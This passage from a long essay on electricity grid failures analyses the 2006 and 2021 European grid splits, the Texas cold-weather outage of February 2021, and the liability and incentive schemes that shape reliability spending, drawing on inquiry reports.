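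Each island then has to balance its own supply and demand. Generators first release their primary reserve, spare output that responds automatically within seconds. If the frequency keeps falling, relays in the local networks detect the drop and start disconnecting customers without instruction from a control room. The European rules of 2006 called for them to disconnect 10 to 20 per cent of consumption, starting at 49 Hz, with further stages every 0.3 to 0.5 Hz below that. The last stage was at 47.5 Hz, below which power stations may disconnect to protect their equipment and the island can lose power.

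The relays work in stages because nobody knows the shortfall in advance, and cutting off too many customers creates a surplus. With a shortfall of 20 per cent and the same inertia, the frequency falls from 50 Hz to 49 Hz in one second. If the first stage then removes half the shortfall, the frequency falls at 0.5 Hz per second and reaches a second stage at 48.6 Hz 0.8 seconds later. If that stage removes the other half, the fall stops. Operators can disconnect customers by hand only when a shortage builds up more slowly, as in Texas in February 2021.

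After a separation, operators have to resynchronise the islands, or bring them back into step and reconnect them. Islands at slightly different frequencies drift in and out of step, and closing the switch between them at the wrong moment sends a surge through the line. Automatic devices therefore close the switch only when the frequencies, voltages and positions in the cycle nearly match.

Splitting a grid does not guarantee that the separated parts will keep their power. *Report on the events of September 28th, 2003 culminating in the separation* (2004), by Italy's energy regulator, AEEG, describes how Italy separated from the continental grid that night and then blacked out almost completely. Load shedding also failed to stop the voltage-driven collapse in Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

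### The line over the Ems

The events leading to the 2006 split began when the Meyer Werft shipyard asked the grid company E.ON Netz to switch off a double power line across the river Ems at 01:00 on 5 November, so that a cruise ship could pass on its way to the North Sea. E.ON Netz had switched off the line for the yard's ships several times before. E.ON Netz and its neighbours, TenneT and RWE, calculated that their grids would still meet the N-1 rule, and E.ON Netz and TenneT agreed to reduce cross-border capacity by 350 megawatts during the planned outage. The main account is the *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid companies.

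On 3 November the yard asked to bring the time forward to 22:00 on 4 November. E.ON Netz agreed but did not tell its neighbours until 19:00 that day, when the auction rules no longer allowed a cut in trade. Its staff also wrongly judged from experience, without a calculation, that the grid would meet the N-1 rule once the line was switched off. Most UCTE members ran such calculations regularly, but E.ON Netz had no automatic tool for them in its control centre.

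E.ON Netz switched off the line at 21:39. More than 600 megawatts moved onto another line, which ran between E.ON Netz's Landesbergen substation and RWE's Wehrendorf substation. The relay at RWE's end was set to disconnect that line at 2,100 amperes, and the one at E.ON Netz's end at 3,000. E.ON Netz said that its grid dispatchers did not know about the lower setting. RWE said that it had supplied the figure in 2003 and had mentioned its settings again by telephone that evening.

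At 22:08 RWE called E.ON Netz to ask for urgent action, and the dispatchers there decided to connect two busbars, the heavy conductors to which a substation's lines attach, at Landesbergen. They expected this to lower the current by about 80 amperes, but they had not simulated it, and the current rose by 67 amperes. The relay at Wehrendorf opened the line two seconds later, and within another 16 seconds the European grid had split into three parts.

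E.ON's inquiry blamed "errors of human assessment" and ruled out technical failure, according to Agence Europe's *E.ON seeks to clear itself by attributing blackout on 4 November* (2006). UCTE also found no technical failure, but it identified the breach of the N-1 rule and poor coordination between companies as the two main causes. On that reading, better judgement by one shift would not have been enough, because the company needed to use a calculation instead of relying on judgement.

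### Three islands

The western island, which stretched from Portugal to western Germany, lost 8,940 megawatts of imports, equal to about 5 per cent of its generation. Its frequency dropped to about 49 Hz in eight seconds. Relays then disconnected about 16,000 megawatts of demand, and the frequency stopped falling 11 seconds after the split. Control-room staff later disconnected another 663 megawatts by hand, 4 per cent of the total demand disconnected.

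The total was nearly twice the lost imports because about 10,900 megawatts of generation also disconnected while the island was already short of power. Most of these generators were small wind farms and combined heat and power plants on local networks, where the rules generally required them to stay connected only down to 49.5 Hz.

The load shedding was uneven, from 3 per cent of demand in the Netherlands to 19 per cent in Portugal. Switzerland was still installing its scheme. Some relays did not act because their measurements could be wrong by up to 0.15 Hz and the frequency had only just reached the threshold. Dispatchers brought the frequency back to 50 Hz by starting about 16,800 megawatts of generation, mostly hydroelectric, out of a declared reserve of 18,500. They would have had very little reserve left to cover another large loss in that quarter of an hour.

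The north-eastern island instead had a surplus of more than 10,000 megawatts. Its frequency rose to 51.4 Hz, and the automatic disconnection of about 6,200 megawatts of wind power brought it down to 50.3 Hz. Minutes later the wind farms began to reconnect automatically, and dispatchers could not stop them. Large flows of power from northern Germany into Poland and the Czech Republic loaded one Czech line to 140 per cent of its limit. UCTE concluded that there was "a real danger of further splitting". Polish and Czech dispatchers cut output at their own power stations to absorb the surplus, but this drew still more power across their borders. Dispatchers then eased the overloads for some minutes by raising output and adjusting transformers in south-western Poland, and by cutting output and starting the pumps of storage plants in eastern Germany. The flows returned to acceptable levels only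 after the island rejoined the western one. The third island, in the south-east, was short of only about 770 megawatts and shed no load.

Companies tried to reconnect the islands largely on their own, and most did not learn until the next day that there had been three islands. Seven attempts failed because the islands swung against each other and the lines tripped again. Dispatchers at E.ON Netz saw that a single line could not keep the islands connected and began closing several in quick succession. At 22:47 a shorter line, closer to power stations in the west, stayed connected, and the south-eastern island joined two minutes later. Meanwhile, some local network companies reconnected customers before the frequency had returned to normal, which slowed the recovery.

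UCTE accepted that reconnecting without coordination was risky but judged that a coordinated reconnection would have taken much longer, during which the north-eastern island might have split again. The researchers who studied aircraft carriers admired this kind of local initiative. Engineers had planned the load shedding, and operators kept the north-eastern island from splitting, but luck also helped contain the failure because nobody had chosen where the grid would break. UCTE expected any future split to follow a different and largely unpredictable line.

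### The switch at Ernestinovo

The evidence on the second split comes mainly from *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021), a report by ENTSO-E, the association that had taken over UCTE's work. On Friday 8 January, demand was low in the Balkans because the weather was warm and people had just celebrated Orthodox Christmas, while central and western Europe were cold. About 5,800 megawatts flowed north-west across the line where the grid would split.

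Some of this power passed through Ernestinovo, a Croatian substation with two busbars connected by a switch called a coupler. A line from the substation to Hungary had been out of service since 5 January. ENTSO-E calculated that the coupler would have carried about 400 megawatts less if the line had been running.

Alarms about the busbar coupler sounded several times between noon and 14:00 in the control room of HOPS, the Croatian grid company. Simulations forecast no further overload, and the dispatchers judged the situation stable. But the grid model that HOPS supplied for Europe's shared security calculations treated the two busbars as a single point and left out the coupler, so the automatic N-1 checks could not cover its failure. After 14:00 the flow rose above the forecast. The dispatchers were discussing what to do when a relay opened the coupler at 14:04:25.

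The power moved onto two transformers, which tripped, and then onto a line in Serbia, which overloaded. After that line disconnected, the two halves of the grid could not stay synchronized. Within 20 seconds, relays opened every line between them, from the border of Romania and Ukraine to the Adriatic coast.

The separation left the north-western island 5,800 megawatts short. Its frequency fell to 49.74 Hz in about 15 seconds, according to *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021* (2021), by the Polish grid company PSE. Automatic schemes disconnected about 1,300 megawatts of industrial demand in France and 400 in Italy, under contracts with the companies affected. Direct-current links brought in up to 535 megawatts from the Nordic countries and 60 from Great Britain. General load shedding, which had cut off households in 2006, was not needed.

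The south-eastern island was much smaller and had a surplus of the same 5,800 megawatts. Its frequency rose five times as fast as the north-western island's fell, and reached 50.6 Hz. A protection scheme in Turkey shut down 975 megawatts of generation and prevented a local blackout. Unplanned losses of demand were minor, the largest being about 191 megawatts in Romania.

As in 2006, people reconnected the grid. The German company Amprion coordinated the frequency in the north-west. Under the rules, the Romanian company should have done so in the south-east, but its staff were dealing with trouble on their own grid, so the Serbian company took over. The Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian companies agreed on three strong points for joining the islands and began with the Ernestinovo coupler. The grid was reconnected at 15:08.

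### How much of the improvement was hardening

| | 4 November 2006 | 8 January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in the importing island | 8,940 megawatts | 5,800 megawatts |
| Speed at which its frequency fell | up to 0.12–0.15 Hz per second | 0.06 Hz per second |
| Its lowest frequency | about 49 Hz | 49.74 Hz |
| Demand disconnected there to save it | about 17,000 megawatts, mostly ordinary customers | about 1,700 megawatts, industrial customers under contract |
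| Highest frequency in the main exporting island | 51.4 Hz | 50.6 Hz |
| Time until all islands had rejoined | just under 40 minutes | just over an hour |

ENTSO-E concluded that companies handled the 2021 split better, partly because of the lessons of 2006 and the binding European rules that followed. This is the industry's assessment of itself, although regulators also sat on the 2021 panel. The best evidence is the shared information system that the companies introduced after 2006, which let every control room see that a serious disturbance was under way. The companies had also agreed on roles for coordinating the response. Reconnection took longer in 2021, but the delay mattered less because both islands were stable and operators were not rushing to save overloaded lines.

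The reforms had little to do with how severely each split disturbed the grid. How fast frequency first falls depends on the power shortfall and the grid's inertia, and better emergency plans could change neither. In 2021 the shortfall was about a third smaller than in 2006, and the frequency fell at half the speed or less. More power stations were probably running on the cold Friday afternoon of the 2021 split than late on the Saturday evening of the 2006 one, which would have added inertia.

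The 2021 shortfall was only moderately smaller than the one in 2006, but it affected customers far less because of the frequency thresholds. In 2006 the frequency fell below 49.5 Hz and small generators disconnected, which more than doubled the original shortfall. In 2021 the frequency stayed well above that level.

In 2021, the contracted industrial customers and the direct-current links together saved or supplied about 2,300 megawatts, 40 per cent of the shortfall, though ENTSO-E does not present them as products of the 2006 reforms. The same amount would have covered only a quarter of the western shortfall in 2006. Adding the 2,050 megawatts of primary reserve that the west had that night would still have left half the shortfall uncovered, and some households would probably still have lost power.

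The continental grid split again on 24 July 2021, when Spain and Portugal were separated from the rest for about an hour and some customers lost power, according to the *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. The rules were essentially the same as in January, so easier conditions are probably the main reason fewer customers were cut off in January 2021 than in 2006. The reforms probably explain why the recovery was more orderly.

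Several causes of the 2006 separation recurred in 2021. In both cases the grid did not meet the N-1 rule and the dispatchers did not know it. After 2006, UCTE called for regular, automatic N-1 calculations. HOPS had security simulations in 2021, but they did not include the component that failed. E.ON Netz had overlooked the relay setting at Wehrendorf in 2006, and the 2021 panel recommended that neighbouring companies exchange their relay settings.

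The problem of small generators disconnecting has also been only partly fixed. UCTE wanted every generator on a local network, including existing ones, to meet the same standard as large power stations. European rules adopted in 2016 required new generators to stay connected between 49 and 51 Hz but left older ones to national rules. In January 2021, about 5,200 megawatts of generation disconnected even though the frequency never left that range. ENTSO-E warned that a more severe event would disconnect a much higher share, and ACER raised the same concern after the split in July.

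Both splits also happened while large amounts of power were crossing the continent. UCTE explained that engineers had built the links between countries for mutual help in emergencies, but that traders and wind farms now used them to move power every day. ENTSO-E expects these flows to grow. In the OPA model, growing demand uses up the margin that repairs create, and long-distance trade may be using it up in Europe.

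### Less time for the relays

Wind turbines and solar panels usually connect to the grid through power electronics rather than through generators that spin in step with it, so they normally add little or no inertia. ENTSO-E's *The Inertia Challenge in Europe* (2021) projects that inertia will fall steadily between 2025 and 2040. By the formula, halving $H$ doubles how fast the frequency changes. With a 10 per cent shortfall and an $H$ of 2 seconds instead of 5, the frequency falls 1.25 Hz per second and reaches 49 Hz in 0.8 seconds. ENTSO-E treats 1 Hz per second as the practical limit for the European grid, which the same shortfall would reach with an $H$ of 2.5 seconds.

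Control room operators could not have acted within two seconds, so the response depends on automatic equipment, which has less time when the frequency falls faster. A relay has to measure the frequency and open a switch, and some relays wait to avoid reacting to a brief dip. In Portugal's 2006 plan, some of the load shedding at 49 Hz came after a delay of 0.15 seconds, and the next stage was at 48.8 Hz. At 0.5 Hz per second, the frequency drops another 0.075 Hz during that delay. At 1.25 Hz per second, it drops 0.19 Hz, almost to the next stage. Relays could then start disconnecting a second group of customers before the first disconnection had taken effect, turning a shortage of power into a surplus.

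A split leaves the smaller island with only its own share of the grid's inertia, which is why the south-eastern frequency moved so much faster in 2021. A large grid can therefore have enough inertia as a whole even if some of the islands it could split into would have too little. ENTSO-E recommended studies every two years and measures to compensate for lost inertia. Heavy spinning machines that burn no fuel can replace some of it, and batteries can respond within a fraction of a second. Dispatchers would still have most of an hour to reconnect the islands if the automatic equipment had kept them running.

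## Texas in February 2021 and who pays for an outage

The European splits of 2006 and 2021 were complete before anyone in a control room could react, but the Texas grid came close to collapse over about two hours in the early morning of 15 February 2021. Operators saved it by ordering companies to disconnect customers by hand. The main account is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the government agency that supervises NERC.

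The Texas grid did not collapse, but the failure was limited only in the area it affected. More than 4.5 million people in the state lost power, some for as long as four days in freezing weather. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Cities told more than 14 million people to boil their water. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the state's losses at $80 billion to $130 billion.

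### Two hours after midnight

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by a non-profit company, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). This grid can import only about 1,220 megawatts from its neighbours. The grids to the north and east also lost power stations in the February 2021 storm, but together they imported nearly 13,000 megawatts from regions with milder weather. They cut off far fewer customers than ERCOT did, and for a few hours instead of three days.

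Demand in Texas reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts on the evening of 14 February. Power stations began to fail quickly at about 22:00, and within three hours another 6,000 megawatts had gone offline. Across Texas and the neighbouring states, frozen equipment caused 44 per cent of all failures during the storm, and fuel problems, mostly shortages of natural gas, caused another 31 per cent. Gas wells had also frozen, just as households needed more gas for heating.

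ERCOT kept a reserve of 2,300 megawatts, enough to replace a nuclear unit and the next largest unit if both failed at once. This was stricter than the N-1 rule, but it was sized for a few separate breakdowns, not for a common cause like the cold, which disabled power stations all over the state. An average of 34,000 megawatts was unavailable for more than two days.

ERCOT first called on customers who had agreed to reduce their use in an emergency. When that was not enough, it ordered local power companies to cut electricity to some customers.

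| Time on 15 February | Frequency (Hz) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 01:20 | 59.944 | ERCOT orders the first 1,000 megawatts of load shedding |
| 01:45 | 59.820 | It orders another 1,000 |
| 01:50 | 59.496 | It orders another 3,000 |
| 01:51 | below 59.4 | A nine-minute timer starts on relays at many power stations |
| 01:54 | 59.304 | Lowest point |
| 01:55 | 59.306 | ERCOT orders another 3,500 |
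| later in 01:55 | 59.401 | The frequency leaves the danger zone |
| 02:00 | rising | ERCOT orders another 2,000, making 10,500 in all |

The operators had time to do this because the frequency fell slowly. Between 01:44 and 01:49 it dropped by about 0.001 Hz per second, less than a hundredth as fast as in western Europe in 2006. Stations failed one after another instead of all at once, and those still running had far more inertia than ERCOT's minimum. People contained this failure, by the test used for the earlier cases.

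Operators had a harder time limiting how long the outage lasted. ERCOT's orders to cut power peaked at 20,000 megawatts that evening, but utilities had planned to rotate much smaller cuts among neighbourhoods. They had to spare hospitals and other critical customers, and keep a quarter of demand on the relays that would disconnect it automatically if the frequency fell again. That left too few lines to rotate the cuts, so the same homes stayed without power. Some of the cuts also hit gas facilities, because many owners had never registered them as critical. FERC and NERC could not establish how much gas the power stations lost this way.

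### What the four minutes and 37 seconds measured

ERCOT's rules let power stations disconnect if the grid's frequency stays at or below 59.4 Hz for nine minutes, because running too slowly can damage their turbines. The frequency stayed below that level for four minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, about 17,000 megawatts of generation would have disconnected. ERCOT showed its board this timeline nine days later. "That is what we cannot allow to happen," Bill Magness, ERCOT's chief executive, told the board, according to S&P Global (2021). KERA News' *Texas' Power Grid Was 4 Minutes And 37 Seconds Away From Collapsing* (2021) took its title from the time left before the nine minutes ran out.

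The figure correctly measures how long the relays would have waited. It is a less certain measure of how close Texas came to a total blackout, because another defence remained. At 59.3 Hz, other automatic relays were due to disconnect at least 5 per cent of demand, about 3,100 megawatts. The frequency bottomed out only 0.004 Hz above that threshold according to FERC and NERC, or 0.002 Hz according to the ERCOT figure reported by Community Impact (2021). Some of these relays disconnected about 276 megawatts anyway.

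A slightly deeper fall would therefore have triggered a cut almost as large as the one ERCOT ordered a minute later, and it might have worked just as well. FERC and NERC warn that the automatic cut could also have pushed voltage or frequency too high and disconnected more power stations. They say only a detailed simulation could show how far the blackout would have spread.

The more dangerous possibility was that the frequency would stay between 59.3 and 59.4 Hz. In that range the timers at the power stations were running, but automatic load shedding would not start, so the grid depended entirely on its operators. If 17,000 megawatts had then disconnected, Texas would have lost about 28 per cent of the generation still running. The automatic relays covered about 25 per cent of demand, so they would probably have fallen short even if every relay had worked and no other power station had failed.

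As the frequency recovered after 01:55, it rose so quickly that the boiler of a 933-megawatt coal unit could not adjust, and the unit shut down. In all, low or fast-changing frequency caused nearly 4,000 megawatts of coal and gas generation to disconnect or reduce output. The operators had to cut enough demand to offset this loss as well as the loss of the units that had frozen.

### Restarting a dead grid

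After a total blackout, ERCOT would have needed a black start. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can produce any. A few can start on their own, usually with a small generator on site. Operators use one of these to energise a line to a larger station, which then starts and supplies others. Each restarted area runs separately at first, so operators have to connect just enough customers at each step to match its output, and later resynchronise it with the other areas.

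ERCOT had 28 black-start units at 13 power plants, according to the Cynthia and George Mitchell Foundation's *Texans pay millions for units that can restart power grid*. At about 01:45, when the danger of collapse was greatest, four were out of service and two could run only at reduced output, which removed 14 per cent of the total capacity. During the storm, 82 per cent of the units had trouble at some point, though not all at once. A restart that night would have begun with most of the units working, but it could have lasted for days while more of them failed.

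All 28 power stations meant to restart the grid used natural gas as their main fuel, and only some could switch to oil. Getting gas would have been the hardest part of a restart, because gas wells, processing plants and some pipeline compressors need electricity from the grid. ERCOT warned of a blackout lasting weeks or even months, according to T&D World's *When Minutes Are Critical*. Nobody has tested that estimate, but Texas could not have relied on neighbouring grids to speed up the restart, as most grids can.

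More than two years later, the dependence on gas remained. FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) reports that ERCOT had used simulations to check that it had enough black-start units, but the simulations assumed an uninterrupted gas supply. Some owners kept enough oil on site to run their units for three or four days. The study's recommendations, all voluntary, were that ERCOT and the gas industry plan a restart together, store gas away from the wells and test whether units can start entirely on oil.

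### Warnings from 1989 and 2011

This kind of failure had happened in Texas twice before. In December 1989, cold weather disabled power stations, and utilities had to cut off customers. The state's Public Utility Commission investigated and recommended, but did not require, that owners protect their equipment against freezing. The cold returned in February 2011, and ERCOT shed load for more than seven hours. Federal investigators found that the precautions had lapsed over the years and that many of the stations that failed in 1989 had failed again.

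The 2011 investigators made 26 recommendations for the electricity industry, several of which addressed problems that recurred in 2021. They advised owners to find out what temperatures their power stations could withstand, but ten years later many owners in Texas still did not know. They also advised local companies to review which gas facilities needed protection from load shedding, but in 2021 companies cut off gas facilities that nobody had identified as needing it. Across the storm area, 81 per cent of the failures from freezing happened at temperatures above the limit the unit's owner had stated. In ERCOT, 26 units had no winter plan.

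Some of the hardening after 2011 lasted. ERCOT visited power stations before winter, ran workshops and required owners to declare that they had completed their preparations. But its staff could check only whether an owner had followed its plan, and they struggled to judge whether the plan was good. Owners of 18 gas units reported that they would finish essential work, such as repairing the heating cables on pipes, as late as 23 December. FERC and NERC saw no meaningful follow-up with owners who missed the deadline.

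The binding reliability standards that followed the 2003 blackout did not require owners to prepare power stations for cold. After another cold spell in January 2018, investigators recommended a standard that would. FERC approved a first version in August 2021, six months after the disaster.

The weather was also within what an owner could have expected. The winter of 1989 was colder in Houston, and several earlier storms had brought comparable ice. The 2021 storm was so destructive because far more generating capacity failed. S&P Global reported that ERCOT had 52,277 megawatts forced out of service at the worst point, compared with 14,702 in 2011.

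### Binding rules and milder tests

Texas acted quickly after the February 2021 outage. Senate Bill 3, which the governor signed that June, required owners of power stations to prepare for extreme weather, allowed inspections and raised the maximum fine to $1 million per violation per day. A state rule of October 2021 gave owners until 1 December to install windbreaks, repair insulation and fix whatever had failed in February. A later rule set temperatures that power stations must be able to withstand. Rules adopted in 2022 also required gas facilities on a new state map of critical infrastructure to prepare. EOP-012, a federal standard with temperature requirements, took effect in October 2024.

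Other changes were slower. By December 2022, the state map was complete, but new links between Texas and other grids were still proposals, according to FERC's follow-up on the recommendations, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2022).

ERCOT has not had to order rotating outages in a winter storm since February 2021. In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott forced utilities in the south-eastern United States to shed about 5,400 megawatts, and the Tennessee Valley Authority cut off customers for the first time in its history. ERCOT met demand of about 74,000 megawatts that week without rotating outages. In February 2025, it met a winter record of more than 80,000 megawatts, above the roughly 77,000 it estimates customers would have used at the peak of the 2021 storm. It also avoided rotating outages during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, although ice brought down local lines.

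This is encouraging, but as with the second European split, easier conditions explain part of it. None of these storms kept the whole state as cold for as long as the one in 2021. Texas also had about 10,000 megawatts of batteries by early 2025, up from a few hundred in 2021. Developers built most of them to profit from price swings, and no winter rule required them. The new rules have probably reduced the number of frozen power stations, because they directly address the main cause of failure. But no storm has yet tested whether enough gas would flow in a week like that of February 2021.

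A failure recurred sooner in Australia's telephone network. On 8 November 2023, Optus, the country's second-largest operator, lost its network for most of a day, and more than 2,000 people could not reach the emergency number. Many of their phones had stayed connected to Optus towers instead of switching to a rival's network, which would have carried the call. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from its review, and the communications regulator fined Optus more than A$12 million. On 18 September 2025, a botched firewall upgrade at Optus blocked hundreds of emergency calls over about 13 hours, and authorities linked deaths to the outage. Ordinary calls still worked this time, so nothing alerted the company's engineers. This is a worse sign for hardening than a lapse over decades, because the regulator and the public had been watching Optus closely for nearly two years.

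### The price of 1,000 megawatt-hours

The first premise of the argument for bounded failures is that operators bear the cost of outages. This can be checked using the value of lost load, an estimate of what a unit of undelivered electricity costs the customers who go without it. The estimate is usually based on surveys that ask people and firms what an outage would cost them or what they would pay to avoid one. In a 2024 study for ERCOT, the consultancy Brattle Group put it at $35,685 per megawatt-hour.

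Suppose a utility sells electricity for $120 per megawatt-hour and saves $30 in fuel on each megawatt-hour it does not produce. A fault then leaves a town without 1,000 megawatt-hours.

| | Per megawatt-hour | For 1,000 megawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Sales the utility loses | $120 | $120,000 |
| Fuel it saves | $30 | $30,000 |
| Its net loss | $90 | $90,000 |
| Its customers' loss | $35,685 | $35,685,000 |

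The customers lose almost 400 times as much as the utility. If $2 million of work would have prevented the outage, it would have avoided losses of nearly 18 times that amount, but left the utility $1.9 million worse off. In much of Texas the gap is wider because separate companies generate, deliver and sell electricity. A company that owns only the local lines might lose $45 per megawatt-hour in delivery charges.

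Estimates of the value of lost load vary widely, depending on who loses power, when and for how long. Surveys about outages of a few hours are little help in estimating the losses from four days without heating. But the argument holds without a precise figure, because even if the Brattle Group's estimate were ten times too high, customers would still lose about 40 times as much as the utility.

Utilities have another reason to spend on reliability where a regulator sets their prices. They can usually recover the cost of approved equipment from customers and earn a return on it, so a utility may be keen to build a stronger line. The regulator's decision then drives the spending, and the premise that outages hurt the company does little to explain it.

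### Who can sue

The law mostly shields power companies from liability for their customers' losses, although making them pay could close the gap. An American utility's tariff, the approved document that sets its prices and terms, usually excludes liability for interruptions unless the company was grossly negligent or acted deliberately, much as software makers limit their liability in licences. Under the standard terms in Texas, electricity delivery companies do not guarantee an uninterrupted supply, and customers cannot claim for lost profits.

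Courts have further limited who can recover damages. During the New York City blackout of 1977, Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant, fell on the dark basement stairs of his apartment building. Although a jury in another case found the utility, Consolidated Edison, grossly negligent, New York's highest court rejected Strauss's claim in 1985 because his landlord, not he, had the contract for electricity on the stairs. The judges feared that the company would otherwise face claims from millions of people.

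Lawsuits over the 2021 Texas outages have had similar results. In 2023, a Houston appeals court ruled that power generators owed retail customers no duty to keep supplying electricity. In 2025, the Texas Supreme Court found the claims against delivery companies inadequate as written but let the plaintiffs try again to show gross negligence.

ERCOT itself is immune from lawsuits. The Texas Supreme Court ruled five to four in June 2023 that ERCOT, although a private company, performs a government function and shares the state's immunity. A reasonable argument for this is that ERCOT has no shareholders and covers its costs from a fee on electricity, so its customers would end up paying any damages. But for the same reasons, the organisation whose operators saved the grid that night would have lost almost nothing if they had failed.

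A utility that owed $35,685 for every missing megawatt-hour would charge much higher prices or go bankrupt after one bad storm. Liability limits avoid this, but they leave the cost of an outage with customers, who can do little to prevent one.

### Nine thousand dollars

Owners of power stations in Texas had a much stronger incentive to be ready for a shortage than the companies that deliver electricity. Power station owners earn money mainly by selling energy, without the separate payments for being available that some other markets offer. To make readiness worthwhile, Texas let the wholesale price rise as high as $9,000 per megawatt-hour in a shortage, which was also its official value of lost load. On 15 February 2021, regulators ordered ERCOT to raise the price after noticing that it was well below the maximum even though ERCOT was cutting off customers.

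At that price, a 300-megawatt power station that ran for three days could sell electricity worth

$$300 \times 72 \times 9{,}000 \approx \$194 \text{ million}$$

before paying for fuel, which had also become extremely expensive. A station that froze earned nothing. If its owner had promised the power in advance, the owner had to buy it from someone else at $9,000. Heating cables and insulation cost a tiny fraction of this. If the incentive premise holds anywhere, it should hold here, yet owners had left the stations unprepared.

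One likely reason is that past experience made the danger look small. In 2011 the maximum price was $3,000 and the load shedding lasted about 7.4 hours, so the same station stood to lose less than $7 million in sales. An owner who planned for a repeat of 2011 would have underestimated the potential loss in 2021 by a factor of almost 30. A high price does not correct the error of inferring future risks only from past ones. Owners could also do little about frozen gas wells.

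The price also sent much of the money to the wrong companies. Vistra, one of the largest generators, put its loss at about $1.6 billion, partly because its power stations could not get enough gas. Energy Transfer, a pipeline company, gained about $2.4 billion. Frozen wells had helped cut gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana by more than half at its lowest point, and companies that still had gas to sell profited from the shortage.

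ERCOT kept the price at $9,000 until the morning of 19 February, about 33 hours after it had told companies to reconnect the last customers. The state's independent market monitor recommended correcting the prices for that period. It said the high prices had added $16 billion to the value of the power traded, although much less money changed hands because many buyers had fixed-price contracts. Regulators refused to correct the prices, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld their pricing orders in 2024.

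Brazos Electric, a cooperative that supplied rural areas, received bills of about $2 billion and filed for bankruptcy. Texas then allowed electricity and gas companies to cover billions of dollars in costs with bonds, which customers repay through charges on their bills, in some cases over decades. Many of the people who lost power will therefore also pay for the emergency prices. The state has since lowered the maximum wholesale price to $5,000 per megawatt-hour, which reduces what buyers pay in an emergency but also weakens the incentive to prepare for one.

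### Britain's rewards and penalties

Great Britain has tried to make the companies that run local electricity networks bear more of their customers' losses. Since 2002 its energy regulator, Ofgem, has set each company targets for the number of interruptions and the average minutes customers spend without power. Companies may collect more revenue if they beat their targets and must collect less if they miss them. Customers who wait too long for reconnection are also entitled to a fixed payment.

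Suppose a network company with two million customers shortens the average time off supply by three minutes a year. That saves 100,000 customer-hours, or 100 megawatt-hours at one kilowatt per customer, which might bring in £4,000 in delivery charges. A 2013 study by the consultancy London Economics put Britain's value of lost load at about £17,000 per megawatt-hour. A reward at that rate would be worth £1.7 million to the company, enough to pay for automatic switches that reroute power around a fault.

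According to Ofgem, interruptions have become about half as common since the scheme began, and the average time without power has fallen by at least as much. The scheme covered every network at once, so there is no comparison group, and cheaper automation would have brought some improvement anyway. Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka's study of 78 American utilities from 1993 to 1999, published in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics* in 2010, supports the same conclusion. Outages lasted longer where regulators rewarded utilities for cutting costs, but not where regulators also set standards for service quality.

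Together these results suggest that incentives work when a regulator designs them around customers' losses, but they are weaker evidence about disasters. Ofgem limits how much a company can gain or lose and adjusts the figures for exceptional events such as severe storms. In November 2021, Storm Arwen cut power to about a million British customers, nearly 4,000 of them for more than a week. The networks paid about £30 million in compensation but mostly escaped the penalties that ordinary faults on that scale would have brought. If large blackouts carry as much of the risk as the North American records suggest, a scheme that excludes them encourages companies to reduce the outages that were already the least dangerous.

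### How to read a near miss

If only total blackouts counted as failures, the night of 15 February would be a success. If a grid had five such nights, each with a 20 per cent chance of collapse, it would have about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of surviving all five. About a third of such grids would therefore have no total blackouts on record, even though they had faced the same risk as the grids that collapsed.

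American nuclear regulators avoid this problem by estimating how likely each serious reactor fault was to lead to core damage. They take the failures that occurred as given and calculate the chance that the remaining defences would also have failed. They record the event as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the Texas grid, though the simulation that FERC and NERC described would be a start. An estimate would have to include the chance that another large unit failed while the frequency was at its lowest, and the chance that operators waited a few minutes longer.

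People tend to treat near misses as successes. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in experiments they published in *Management Science* in 2008. Participants, including students and NASA staff, judged a manager who had skipped checks before launching a spacecraft. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed because of a design flaw, and in a third the same flaw appeared but a lucky alignment with the sun saved the mission. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

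In another experiment, participants decided whether a rover on Mars should drive on through a likely dust storm or wait. Everyone knew the chance that a storm would wreck the rover. Those who also learned that earlier rovers had come through storms unharmed chose to drive on more often. Their estimates of the probability did not change much, but the same probability felt less dangerous to them.

Later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people's response to a near miss depends on how it is described. People were less inclined to protect a house when they heard it had come through earlier hurricanes undamaged. This effect weakened or reversed when the account also made clear how easily those storms could have caused damage. The choices were hypothetical, so the tendency may not hold in a company with engineers and lawyers.

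The response to the cold spell of January 2018 fits the pattern. One large breakdown would have forced operators in the south-central states to shed load, but no customer lost power to load shedding, and a binding standard took more than three years. In 2021 Texas passed its law within four months of hearing that the grid had been minutes from collapse. Legislators were responding to a disaster as well as a near miss, and the deaths and days without heating probably did more to get the law passed than the news that the grid had nearly collapsed.

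## The Spanish and Portuguese blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, a mild and sunny Monday, the power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed completely, as the Texas grid nearly had in 2021. More than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts from European grid companies and regulators, which published its final report on 20 March 2026. The panel called the blackout the most severe on the European grid in more than 20 years in its media briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026). The blackout was also the first to result from overvoltage, meaning voltage too high for the equipment on the grid.

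The failures in Ohio, Germany, Croatia and Texas all began with overloaded equipment or a shortage of power. Spain and Portugal's automatic defences against a shortage worked as designed, but they could not stop a different kind of cascade.

### Voltage and reactive power

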